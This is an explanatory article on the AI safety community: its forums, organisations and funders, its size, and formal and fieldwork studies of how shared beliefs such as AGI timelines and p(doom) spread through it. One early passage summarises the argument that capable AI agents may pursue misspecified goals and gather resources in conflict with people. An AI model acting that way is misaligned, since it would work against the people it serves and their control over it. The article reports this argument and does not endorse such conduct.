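# How beliefs about advanced AI form in the AI safety community: forums, local hubs and their effects

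## Who the AI safety community is and where it meets

The AI safety community is a loose network of people and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. They share a few web forums and funders, and are concentrated in a few cities, mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford. Somewhat more than a thousand people work in the community full time. Much of its thinking first appeared on mailing lists, blogs and forums, before universities took up the subject.

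Three claims recur in most of this writing: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, may arrive soon; its goals may not match human goals; and the result could be a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Members call the problem of getting the goals right "alignment". They call their forecasts of when AGI will arrive "timelines", and the probability a person gives to the worst outcome their "p(doom)".

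In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the reasoning that usually connects these claims. The argument is that as AI systems grow more capable, they also gain agency, meaning they can take long sequences of actions towards distant goals without human supervision. Such systems would tend to gather resources, which help with almost any goal, and this would bring them into conflict with people. Proponents point to failures already seen in reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward. Designers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, and a system sometimes learns a goal that fits its training environment but goes wrong elsewhere. A person can accept only part of this argument, for example by expecting AGI within five years but thinking it will be easy to control, or by fearing AGI even though they think it is a century away.

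### From mailing lists to forums

The first of these venues was an email list opened in 1991 by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans beyond their present limits. Max More and Tom Morrow had launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and then founded the Extropy Institute, which ran the list and a series of conferences. The institute's principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and its politics were at first libertarian. More later named Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the participants, in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress. Both went on to shape the AI safety community, Bostrom as a philosopher at Oxford and Yudkowsky as a self-taught writer in California.

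Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, judged the postings on such lists very uneven, but thought the best were far ahead of anything in printed books or journals. He was describing his own circle, so his praise should be discounted somewhat, but the archive does support him on the range of subjects. *A double feature on the Extropians* points out that much of today's argument about AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) already appears there. In September 1998 the list's members held a long debate on the "singularity", the idea that machines smarter than people would bring change too fast for people to follow. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, discussed questions such as whether a human could understand a posthuman mind at all. The contributors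 included the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the term; the economist Robin Hanson; and Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen.

Yudkowsky soon wanted a narrower conversation, so he set up SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list for transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. In a message to the list titled *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeating the basics. The new list still had ties to the old one, since the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first live chat.

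According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how his correspondents reasoned and tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. He withdrew to work on AI safety directly but made less progress than he had hoped. He then turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required, hoping to create a lasting culture that would keep finding and training researchers. He therefore intended these lessons, which later drew thousands of readers, partly as a way to recruit people to AI safety.

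Those lessons first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. It covered how to form more accurate beliefs despite failings such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Timelines Wiki reproduces an early list of contributors, which also includes Bostrom and several academic philosophers and economists. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated there for two months whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind.

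In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays, known as the Sequences, to a new site called LessWrong, a forum for what its users call the art of human rationality. A test version went live on 26 February, and general posting opened on 5 March. Registered readers could write, comment and vote. According to Timelines Wiki, the site at first banned discussion of Yudkowsky's AI institute and "friendly AI", his early name for alignment, but the ban did not last. His serial novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which ran from 2010 to 2015, brought his ideas to a new audience, and four of the institute's larger donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through the novel.

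LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013 at more than 15,000 page views a day. Around 2013 many of its core members stopped posting. Some had moved to the Bay Area and met in person, and others preferred their own blogs, such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. By 2016 some users had declared the site dead. A team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017 with full-time developers instead of volunteers. According to LessWrong's own history, activity recovered and then held steady.

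Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, built a separate site, the EA Forum. According to the site's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry, it grew out of a group blog that ran from 2012 to 2014 and supplied the forum's first posts when it opened in 2014. Its users discuss every cause the movement cares about, including global health, animal welfare and AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the forum, and a dedicated team released a new version in 2018.

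The Alignment Forum opened in the same year. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for mathematical work on AI that dated from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's entry. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented it as a hub for technical research that would also make it easier for newcomers to start. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could post without review, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of answers for new users. Professional work on alignment is not enough to earn membership, because several existing members must first be keen on a candidate's work. In practice newcomers start on LessWrong, which shares its software and database with the Alignment Forum and where the administrators advise candidates to build a record. After eighteen years the community had returned to something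 like SL4's rule of keeping advanced discussion in a protected space, though this time anyone could read it and LessWrong provided an open forum alongside it.

Some members now also want a more academic venue. *An Alignment Journal* announces a planned journal for the field, with philanthropic funding and an editorial board from the alignment community. Its advisers include the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

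### Organisations and the circles they belong to

The oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky and others founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It belongs to the Rationalist community, which grew up around Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. MIRI focused on mathematical research for most of its history and turned to public advocacy in 2024. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, comes from the same community.

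The Future of Humanity Institute was closer to academia. Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and it studied many existential risks until it closed in 2024. Its people wrote for Overcoming Bias and mixed with both rationalists and effective altruists. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which also began in Oxford, supports the Effective Altruism Forum and helps to organise the wider effective altruism community.

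Shared funding links these circles more closely than shared beliefs do. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work and has strong ties to effective altruism. It has given more than $205 million to groups concerned with advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI, though the article is critical. The funder has not always agreed with the groups it supports. When it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, its staff wrote that they had "strong reservations" about the technical research they had reviewed.

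Another part of the community works at AI companies. In the early 2010s, DeepMind gave researchers who cared about alignment more resources and time than universities could, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their own safety teams. From about 2022, as the companies turned their research into products, DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish. Researchers can avoid that control at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, but people move freely between the companies and the non-profits. For example, the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, came from leading AI companies. METR has also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to effective altruism. Such a network is unsurprising in a field that had so few people for so long, but it means that the people who build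 the systems, those who test them and those who pay for the tests often know one another well.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers

The terms "rationalist", "effective altruist" and "AI safety researcher" have different meanings, though outsiders often use them interchangeably. A rationalist here is someone who takes part in the movement around LessWrong and tries to reason with fewer biases. An effective altruist aims to do as much good as possible with limited means, and may spend a whole career on malaria without considering AI. An AI safety researcher works to prevent harm from AI systems and need not belong to either movement.

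Accounts differ on how the rationalists and effective altruists overlap. In September 2026, the economist Noah Smith argued in his newsletter Noahpinion that a White House memo had picked the wrong group when it blamed effective altruism for fears about AI. He wrote that the rationalists descend from the Extropians and worked out the basic ideas, while effective altruism is a largely separate philosophy that attracted some rationalists and joined the discussion late. The dates of the venues support his chronology, since SL4 was discussing superintelligent AI more than a decade before the EA Forum opened. Transformer reports that effective altruism now dominates the AI safety ecosystem, though it is a minor presence in global health and animal welfare. Both accounts can be right, because the rationalists supplied most of the early ideas and the effective altruists later supplied most of the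 money and many of the recruits.

The number of people who belong to both movements is harder to estimate. In the 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Alexander's earlier blog, 736 of 5,981 respondents identified with LessWrong without qualification and 716 with effective altruism. Another 2,536 said they "sort of" identified with LessWrong, and 1,908 with effective altruism. One blog's readers are not a representative sample of either movement, but their answers show that membership is often unclear, since two to four times as many readers claimed each label partly as claimed it outright.

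The boundary of the research field is also disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. Many researchers would accept that definition. In practice, the two philosophers observe, the field tends to reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and treats work on algorithmic bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal or as something else. Where the boundary is drawn affects what the field's members read, whom they work with, and whom governments call as experts. It also affects measurements of how much opinion in the field varies, because a definition that includes only people who worry about catastrophe guarantees that they agree on that concern.

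### How large the field is

According to the most recent count, from September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same analyst had estimated 400 in 2022, including 300 in technical work. Growth was slow until about 2020 and then picked up sharply. The figures for technical staff from 2010 to 2025 best fit a curve growing by 21% a year. Demand for places has grown faster than the field. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

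These numbers are rough. The analyst looked for organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, read their websites, and estimated the staff of each. For institutes with a wider remit, he guessed what share of the people worked on safety. Readers soon found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. A researcher at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The Berkeley researcher also objected that the list left out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and he expected it to have missed more people than it wrongly included. The figure of 1,100 is therefore best taken as a rough count of staff at organisations that present themselves as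 working on AI safety, and as a low estimate of everyone who does such work.

Around 110 of the 1,100 people on the list worked at the large AI companies, and around 135 at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Few civil servants in Brussels probably came to the subject through LessWrong, so as governments hire more of them, the share of the field that came through the forums should fall.

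The rationalist and effective altruist movements together are much larger than the AI safety field. A generous estimate from 2024 put them at 10,000 to 20,000 people worldwide. Most of these people do not work on AI safety, but they read, vote, donate and argue, so they make up much of the researchers' audience.

### Belief outside the university

The community's ideas have always had some ties to academia. Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips in a 2003 philosophy paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Berkeley centre in 2016. But until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, put it to Transformer. People who took the subject seriously therefore had to find other ways to publish, criticise one another and decide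 whose opinion counted.

At universities, newcomers train for years, and anonymous reviewers judge a paper before it is published. A forum post appears immediately, and the readers who comment and vote on it mostly belong to the author's own circle. The administrators of the AI Alignment Forum chose this arrangement because, they argued, immediate publication and ratings from many readers would for now serve a young field better than journals or conferences. Its members had not yet agreed on methods or even on how hard their problem was, so quick exchange seemed more valuable than formal approval. Transformer stresses that ideas escape scrutiny from people with other assumptions, research gathers around a few favourite topics, and the field gives up the public trust that scientists inherit from their institutions. Neither side supports its argument with measurements, and the advantages and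 drawbacks could both be real.

This raises two separate questions for an outsider. The first is about credibility, and asks whether a person who cannot check the arguments has good reason to trust the people who make them. The answer depends on those people's record, their incentives and how well they catch their own mistakes. The second is about diversity, and asks how much the members differ in training, nationality, sex and politics, and how much in what they believe.

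The diversity of a group does not determine whether it is right or how much its members disagree. Hanson and Yudkowsky came out of the same mailing list and wrote for the same blog, but they disagreed at length about how suddenly a powerful AI would emerge. Newcomers from a dozen countries may end up thinking alike if they all learn the subject from the same texts. For years the AI Alignment Forum gave every beginner the same four series of posts to read, credited to just five authors.

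The questions meet when an outsider decides how much weight to give agreement. If a hundred people reach the same conclusion separately, their agreement is strong evidence for it, but it is much weaker evidence if they learned the conclusion from one another or if those who doubted it went elsewhere. LessWrong grew up around the Sequences, and readers who disliked them had little reason to stay. One would therefore expect wide agreement on the site with the main ideas of the Sequences whether those ideas are true or false.

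## What formal models say about shared belief in a close group

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much weaker agreement is as evidence when people learn from one another. Their models are simple enough to solve by hand or run on a computer, and most assume people who reason well and want to be right. When a group in such a model reaches a false conclusion, the cause is therefore who hears what from whom, and in what order. The modellers were thinking of medical research, farming and consumer fads, not AI, so applying their results to the AI safety community requires a separate argument.

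### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people choose one after another, and each has good reason to copy the earlier choices, whatever their own information suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses this idea to explain why groups often conform on very little evidence and why their conformity can collapse suddenly.

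Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a new approach to alignment is promising, and it is initially as likely to be promising as not. Each researcher studies the approach alone and forms a private impression, which is right 70% of the time. Each also sees what earlier researchers decided, but not the impressions behind those decisions. If the evidence is evenly balanced, researchers follow their own impressions.

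Ann decides first and relies only on her own impression. Ben sees her decision and can infer her impression. He follows his own whether or not it agrees with hers, because two conflicting impressions cancel out, so the others can infer his impression from his decision. Carla is the first who may have reason to ignore her own impression. If Ann and Ben both said yes, she says yes even if her own impression is unfavourable, because it cannot outweigh their two favourable ones. Dan knows she would have said yes regardless, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. If Ann and Ben disagreed, their impressions cancel out and Carla relies only on her own, as Ann did.

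A cascade therefore starts once one side leads by two. Two people in a row are both right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the count starts over with the next pair. The chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16%. It also usually starts early, since ten people avoid a cascade only if all five pairs split, which happens about 1% of the time.

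If 25 people instead wrote down their impressions without seeing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. People who decide in turn have the same information, but their votes reveal little of it. A long line of yes votes gives an outsider only as much evidence as two favourable impressions.

These figures depend on how people break ties. In the original model they toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25% at 70% reliability, because Carla cannot tell whether Ben's yes came from his own evidence or from the coin.

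The order of speakers matters as well. If the best-informed person decides first, the second defers to them, and the group ends up with one person's knowledge. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if everyone else is equally well informed, all from the third person onwards do better when the first speaker knows slightly less than the others rather than slightly more. Letting the least informed speak first would often help, though the three economists found it hard to imagine such an order arising by itself. Online, prominent writers tend to set the topic. Ben Garfinkel, a governance researcher, complained in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* about a post in which Yudkowsky presented humanity's early death as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought the post contained no substantial arguments, and he could not imagine the same text by anyone else having nearly as much effect. He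 did not measure the effect, but it is what one would expect from the model when a trusted person speaks first.

A little public news can also undo a cascade, because the thousandth person to join knows hardly more than the third did. In the coin-toss version, news slightly weaker than one person's private impression is enough to make people consult their own judgement again. Occasional news also makes a correct cascade more likely. When private impressions are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without any public news, 86% with an average of one item along the way, and 98% with an average of ten. The economists cite, as a possible real case, a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a new hybrid maize rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided that it tasted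 worse. The case is only suggestive, since growers who had eaten the maize no longer needed to copy anybody.

Two conditions limit how far the model applies to a forum. First, people in the model see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. If they could see everyone's private evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would always change the group's choice. Forum posts usually give reasons, so cascades are more likely where people see only what others did, such as which jobs their friends took or which projects a funder backed. Second, the model offers only two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by the economist Lee that groups generally reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range. Stating a p(doom) of 12% reveals more of a person's own evidence than deciding to change careers does. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a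 later review of three decades of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that learning from others can either pool information efficiently or stop further learning altogether.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Exact numbers help only if listeners know where they came from. Suppose a reader gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three friends each say they expect it, and the reader judges each report to be three times as likely if AGI is coming in that time as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds by 3, so three reports raise them to 27 to 9, a probability of 75%. If all three friends are repeating the same podcast, the reader has only one independent report, so the odds should be 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A reader who counts the repeated reports as separate evidence will be overconfident, and more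 so with each additional friend who repeats the podcast.

In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses this error as a danger of closed networks. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads several copies of the same newspaper and believes the headline more with each copy. He also describes someone who thinks the Paleo diet is best, chooses friends because they think so too, and is then reassured by their agreement. Even if each friend reached the belief independently, choosing them for it guaranteed that they would agree.

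Nguyen accepts an argument by the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey that agreement among people who rely on one another can still count as evidence if they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data, but they know something about how to recognise a reliable specialist. In the example of the three friends, if two of them had checked the podcast's argument well enough for each endorsement to multiply the odds by 1.5, the odds would be 6.75 to 9, or about 43%. The right answer lies between 25% and 75%, depending on how much checking the friends did, which people rarely mention.

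Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that the community was making this mistake. Many members were stating timelines but few had worked out their own, so everyone might be updating on the views of, say, the same ten people. Clarke feared that hearing the same answer repeatedly would make members too confident and lead them to think the question was nearly settled.

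One reader, Evan Gaensbauer, replied that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Gaensbauer was recalling a four-year-old conversation and had forgotten what the threshold was, but his story shows that a copied belief can be correct and should still count only once as evidence. A listener who treated a dozen repetitions as a dozen separate forecasts would have been overconfident, even though the prediction came true.

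Clarke then surveyed users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, and 91 responded. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that they most often named themselves, meaning their own view of the question, and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines at Open Philanthropy. The list was more varied than Clarke had expected, which is weak evidence against the suspicion about ten people. It is weak because anyone could respond, people with views of their own had more reason to do so, and the people named may in turn defer to one another. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a view their own.

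People can copy arguments from each other too. Another reader of Clarke's post, who writes as Emrik, warned that people who hear technical reasons for a short timeline may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are mostly trusting the speaker. The speaker may also leave out the counterarguments. Relying on experts can introduce selection bias as well. In a survey that Emrik quoted, 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all the philosophers who answered. The specialists know the arguments best, but believers are also more likely to enter the speciality. By the same reasoning, the opinions of people who chose a career in AI safety overstate how persuasive the arguments are to everyone who has heard them.

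### How much contact is good for a group

A group can reach a wrong conclusion even if everyone shares all their data honestly and nobody counts any of it twice. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* models this with four medical researchers who are comparing a new treatment with an old one that they understand well. They start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that the new treatment is better. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only two try the new one. It is in fact superior, but by bad luck both trials slightly favor the old one. When all four share their results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favor the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again and no further evidence arrives to correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about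 her colleague's result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

Zollman simulated larger versions of this problem, with 10,000 runs for each network. In some networks, researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer. Among networks of six people, the best predictor of success was the share of possible links that existed, with fewer links being better. In a sparse network, misleading results from bad luck reached only a few people, so somebody usually kept testing the unpopular option until better data came in. Philosophers now call this advantage of sparse networks the Zollman effect.

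*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the effect was clear only in small groups that gathered little data at a time and compared nearly equal options. In Zollman's runs, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the new option back at 50.1%, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group 20.

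Rosenstock and colleagues also objected to limiting contact, because it seems perverse to make people ignore some of the data when data are scarce. A group can get the same protection if some members stubbornly keep exploring the less popular option, or if everyone requires more evidence before dropping it. Rosenstock and colleagues were more confident in another of Zollman's findings, that a group does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle, because it held in every model they looked at. Zollman's later work does not support a general rule against contact. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found that more contact can help a group both to agree and to be right, though not always. Zollman (2010), in *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, found that conformity sometimes makes a group more reliable.

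Zollman's model is a reason to worry about shared taste in research within the AI safety community, and a much weaker reason to worry about shared forecasts. In the model, people learn about an option only by trying it. The same is true of research programmes, since if everyone drops an approach to alignment after two discouraging papers, nobody will produce a third. The narrow conditions for the effect may well hold here, because only a few people work on any one approach, results come slowly, and rival approaches are hard to tell apart. Timelines are different because new AI systems appear whether or not a forecaster expected them, and sceptics and believers see the same results. Zollman himself pointed out that passive observers could still receive evidence for a theory they had given up.

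### Bubbles and echo chambers

The models so far assume that everyone trusts everyone else. Nguyen's main contribution is to distinguish groups that do not hear outsiders from groups that do not believe them. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. He imagines getting all his news from friends who are intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would learn a lot about opera but could miss his country's slide into fascism, even though no friend had misled him. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. Membership requires certain core beliefs, including some that justify this distrust. His example is the audience of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who gave his listeners reasons to dismiss the mainstream press before they had read it.

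Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble has no prior reason to reject an outsider's argument, so hearing it may be enough. In an echo chamber, hearing the argument can strengthen the belief, because members already expect outsiders to be hostile and the argument seems to confirm this. Other writers use both terms loosely. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) points out that inconsistent definitions have produced findings that researchers cannot always compare, and recommends using Nguyen's distinction to address this.

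The AI safety community could easily contain bubbles. Its members have good reasons for choosing their friends, housemates and reading, but they seldom choose them for broad coverage of economics or cognitive science. It is harder to argue that the community is an echo chamber. In a comment on Clarke's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described what he called "anti-deference". He suggested that when a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that current methods cannot produce AGI, people who do not take him seriously may become more convinced that it is near. Miller gave no evidence of how often this happens. Because the community studies bias, its members could also dismiss outsiders as biased instead of answering their arguments.

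Distrust alone does not make an echo chamber, though. Doctors, for example, have good reason to discount what homeopaths say. Nguyen's definition concerns how trust and membership work, not whether the core beliefs are true, so a group can meet it and still be right. To judge whether a group's distrust is justified, one would have to ask whether members can explain why they distrust a particular critic, and whether they would change their minds if that critic turned out to be right.

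### Independent impressions, open deference and bets

The community has long known about these problems. According to the EA Forum's entry on the *Independent impression*, Rolf Nelson, a reader of Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for what people thought before they took other people's opinions into account. Hal Finney, a veteran of the Extropians' list, took up the point in a post. According to the same entry, the idea was then little used until about 2017, when Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, applied it in several posts. Around the same time, Gregory Lewis independently distinguished between belief "by my lights" and belief "all things considered".

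Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, turned this into advice. An independent impression may draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered view also takes that fact into account. Aird's independent impression was that a permanent dystopia might well be more likely than extinction. Few people who had studied such risks agreed, so he moved his all-things-considered view part of the way towards the more common one. He recommended acting on the all-things-considered view while keeping track of the independent impression and sometimes reporting it. In the queue of researchers, Carla would still bet on yes, but if she also told Dan that her own impression was unfavourable, he would learn something from her, and the group could regain the accuracy of its 25 separate judges.

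Some members follow the advice. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, labelled a forecast by its leader Daniel Kokotajlo "all-things-considered" in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). One participant in the discussion of *Broad timelines* usually gives probabilities closer to a non-deferring view to avoid "deference cascades", but admits that deferring and non-deferring views are hard to separate because years of conversation shaped both. This is a weakness in the method, because an impression can contain other people's opinions without its owner knowing, and labelling it independent may then make the double counting worse.

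Clarke's remedy, which requires less introspection, is for people to say whom they are relying on and how. Someone might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after half an hour's thought, that they trust her because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they have no view and do not know whom to trust. A listener who hears three people name Cotra as their source can then count her view once. The method fails if people do not know their sources or will not name them, and Gaensbauer wrote that when he asked, he often got no answer.

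A person who has adopted a strong opinion from others may hesitate to bet money on it, and the outcome of a bet settles who was right. In *Invitation for bets*, a sceptic on the EA Forum offered to bet against any significant automation of labour by language models in the near term, and confirmed in July 2026 that the offer was still open. Bets need a clear question and a date on which either side could collect, so they suit claims about jobs and benchmarks but not extinction, after which nobody could collect. Both people in a bet may also have adopted their opinions from others, so a bet tests a belief without showing where it came from.

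Nguyen nonetheless stresses that all people depend on others for most of what they know, and Aird considered it very inefficient for everyone to form a well-informed view on every question that affects a career. Deference is reasonable when the question matters, checking it would take more time or skill than a person has, and there is some reason to trust the expert besides liking the conclusion. That reason could be a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions or a method that critics have examined. Long-range forecasts about AGI offer little of either, because few of their target dates have passed. A newcomer can still sensibly adopt an informed person's estimate as a starting point, but should be ready to revise it and should not present it to the next newcomer as a separate opinion.

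There is also a case for acting on one's own impression. A commenter on Aird's post argued that if everyone plans around the same all-things-considered view, the whole field will prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the others. Aird partly agreed. When a group divides up its work, the variety that is beneficial in Zollman's model can be useful even if many members turn out to be wrong.

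### What data could check

If cascades are common, private opinions should vary more than public ones. Researchers could ask people for a forecast before they see anyone else's and compare it with what the same people later say openly. Groups with different early speakers should also settle on different answers to the same question. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a way to distinguish cascades from rival explanations, such as punishment of dissenters or a wish to fit in. Minor news can break a cascade but should not disturb those pressures, which grow stronger as more people join. Timelines in the community have sometimes shifted quickly, but this would point to a cascade only if the news behind the shift was minor, because major news would move independent thinkers too.

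If people double count evidence, their confidence in a claim should rise with the number of times they have heard it, even if every report goes back to one source. A study could use citations and conversations to trace claims to their sources, then compare the confidence of people who have heard one source's claim repeated many times with that of people who have heard it once. The people who heard more repetitions should turn out to be more overconfident once it is known whether the claims were true.

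Showing that the Zollman effect occurs in a hub requires evidence about accuracy as well as agreement. Tightly connected groups should reach consensus sooner under almost any conditions, so early agreement does not confirm the effect. The hub would also have to be wrong more often than scattered researchers, mainly on hard questions with little data. A record of abandoned research programmes would be useful evidence, especially if an outsider later revived one successfully. On questions with plentiful data, the results of Rosenstock and colleagues imply that the hub should be just as accurate as scattered researchers and reach consensus faster.

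Researchers could test whether a group is a bubble or an echo chamber by showing members a strong argument from a critic they have not read, and measuring their opinions and their trust in the critic before and after. In a bubble, some members should change their opinions, and trust in the critic should stay the same or rise. In an echo chamber, members should distrust the critic before reading the argument, and rate the same text more highly if it is attributed to an insider. A debate that changes no one's mind would not show which kind of group it is, because people can trust each other's honesty and competence and still weigh the same evidence differently.

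## Fieldwork, interviews and readings of the community's documents

Formal models leave out most of what distinguishes one group from another, such as how newcomers arrive, what they read first and who pays their salaries. A few social scientists have studied these things in the AI safety community by reading its documents and interviewing its members. They describe in detail what members do and how members explain it. Their work cannot show how common a practice is, because they choose the cases and interviewees they expect to be most informative. It also does not test whether the members' beliefs are true.

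### Four places where belief takes shape

The study closest to this subject is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. Ahmed presented it as work in progress at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, along with a second project on how alignment researchers work. The authors use the term "epistemic community" for a group with clear shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the welfare of future people should weigh far more in decisions than it does now) have merged into one such community. In their account, recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

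Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary American computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the forums. Despite attending a university and working in industry, the student learns about AI risk almost entirely from the community. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people follow much the same path, and they look for its causes in four places: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They call their study an analysis of the community's landscape, while *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls it an ethnography. Much of that landscape is public, so readers can examine it themselves.

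Career advice recruits people most directly. The best-known adviser is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers in which they can do the most good. *Now what*, a LessWrong post for people who want to build up the field, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which someone who brings in two others like themselves has doubled their impact. The post accepts that more people would help, but points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. On the EA Forum page *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a user describes choosing between a job in AI safety and one at 80,000 Hours, where they had heard about the safety job. The user wondered whether telling two more people about such jobs would be worth more than doing one. They thought this version of the argument was naive, but did not know what the sophisticated version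 would be.

Courses and reading groups also bring people in. The title of a June 2024 post in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* list reports that the share of people working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37% after a 2022 alignment course. It is unclear how much the course contributed to this rise, since people who sign up are already interested. The figures also don't measure how well they understood the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that some participants skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions, while others notice they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway. The post also considers the counterargument that people can do useful work without working out for themselves why AI safety matters. Some people join for the company. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Justin Hendrix (2024) that she used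 to meet people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they did not agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

Forecasting can make an uncertain claim look established, because a number is easy to quote without the reasoning behind it. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer tried to get everyone at one of his forums on AI to state their p(doom). A senator who hears "10%" cannot tell whether the speaker spent a year on the question or repeated a friend's figure. But people can dispute a number more easily than a vague warning and, for some questions, eventually check it.

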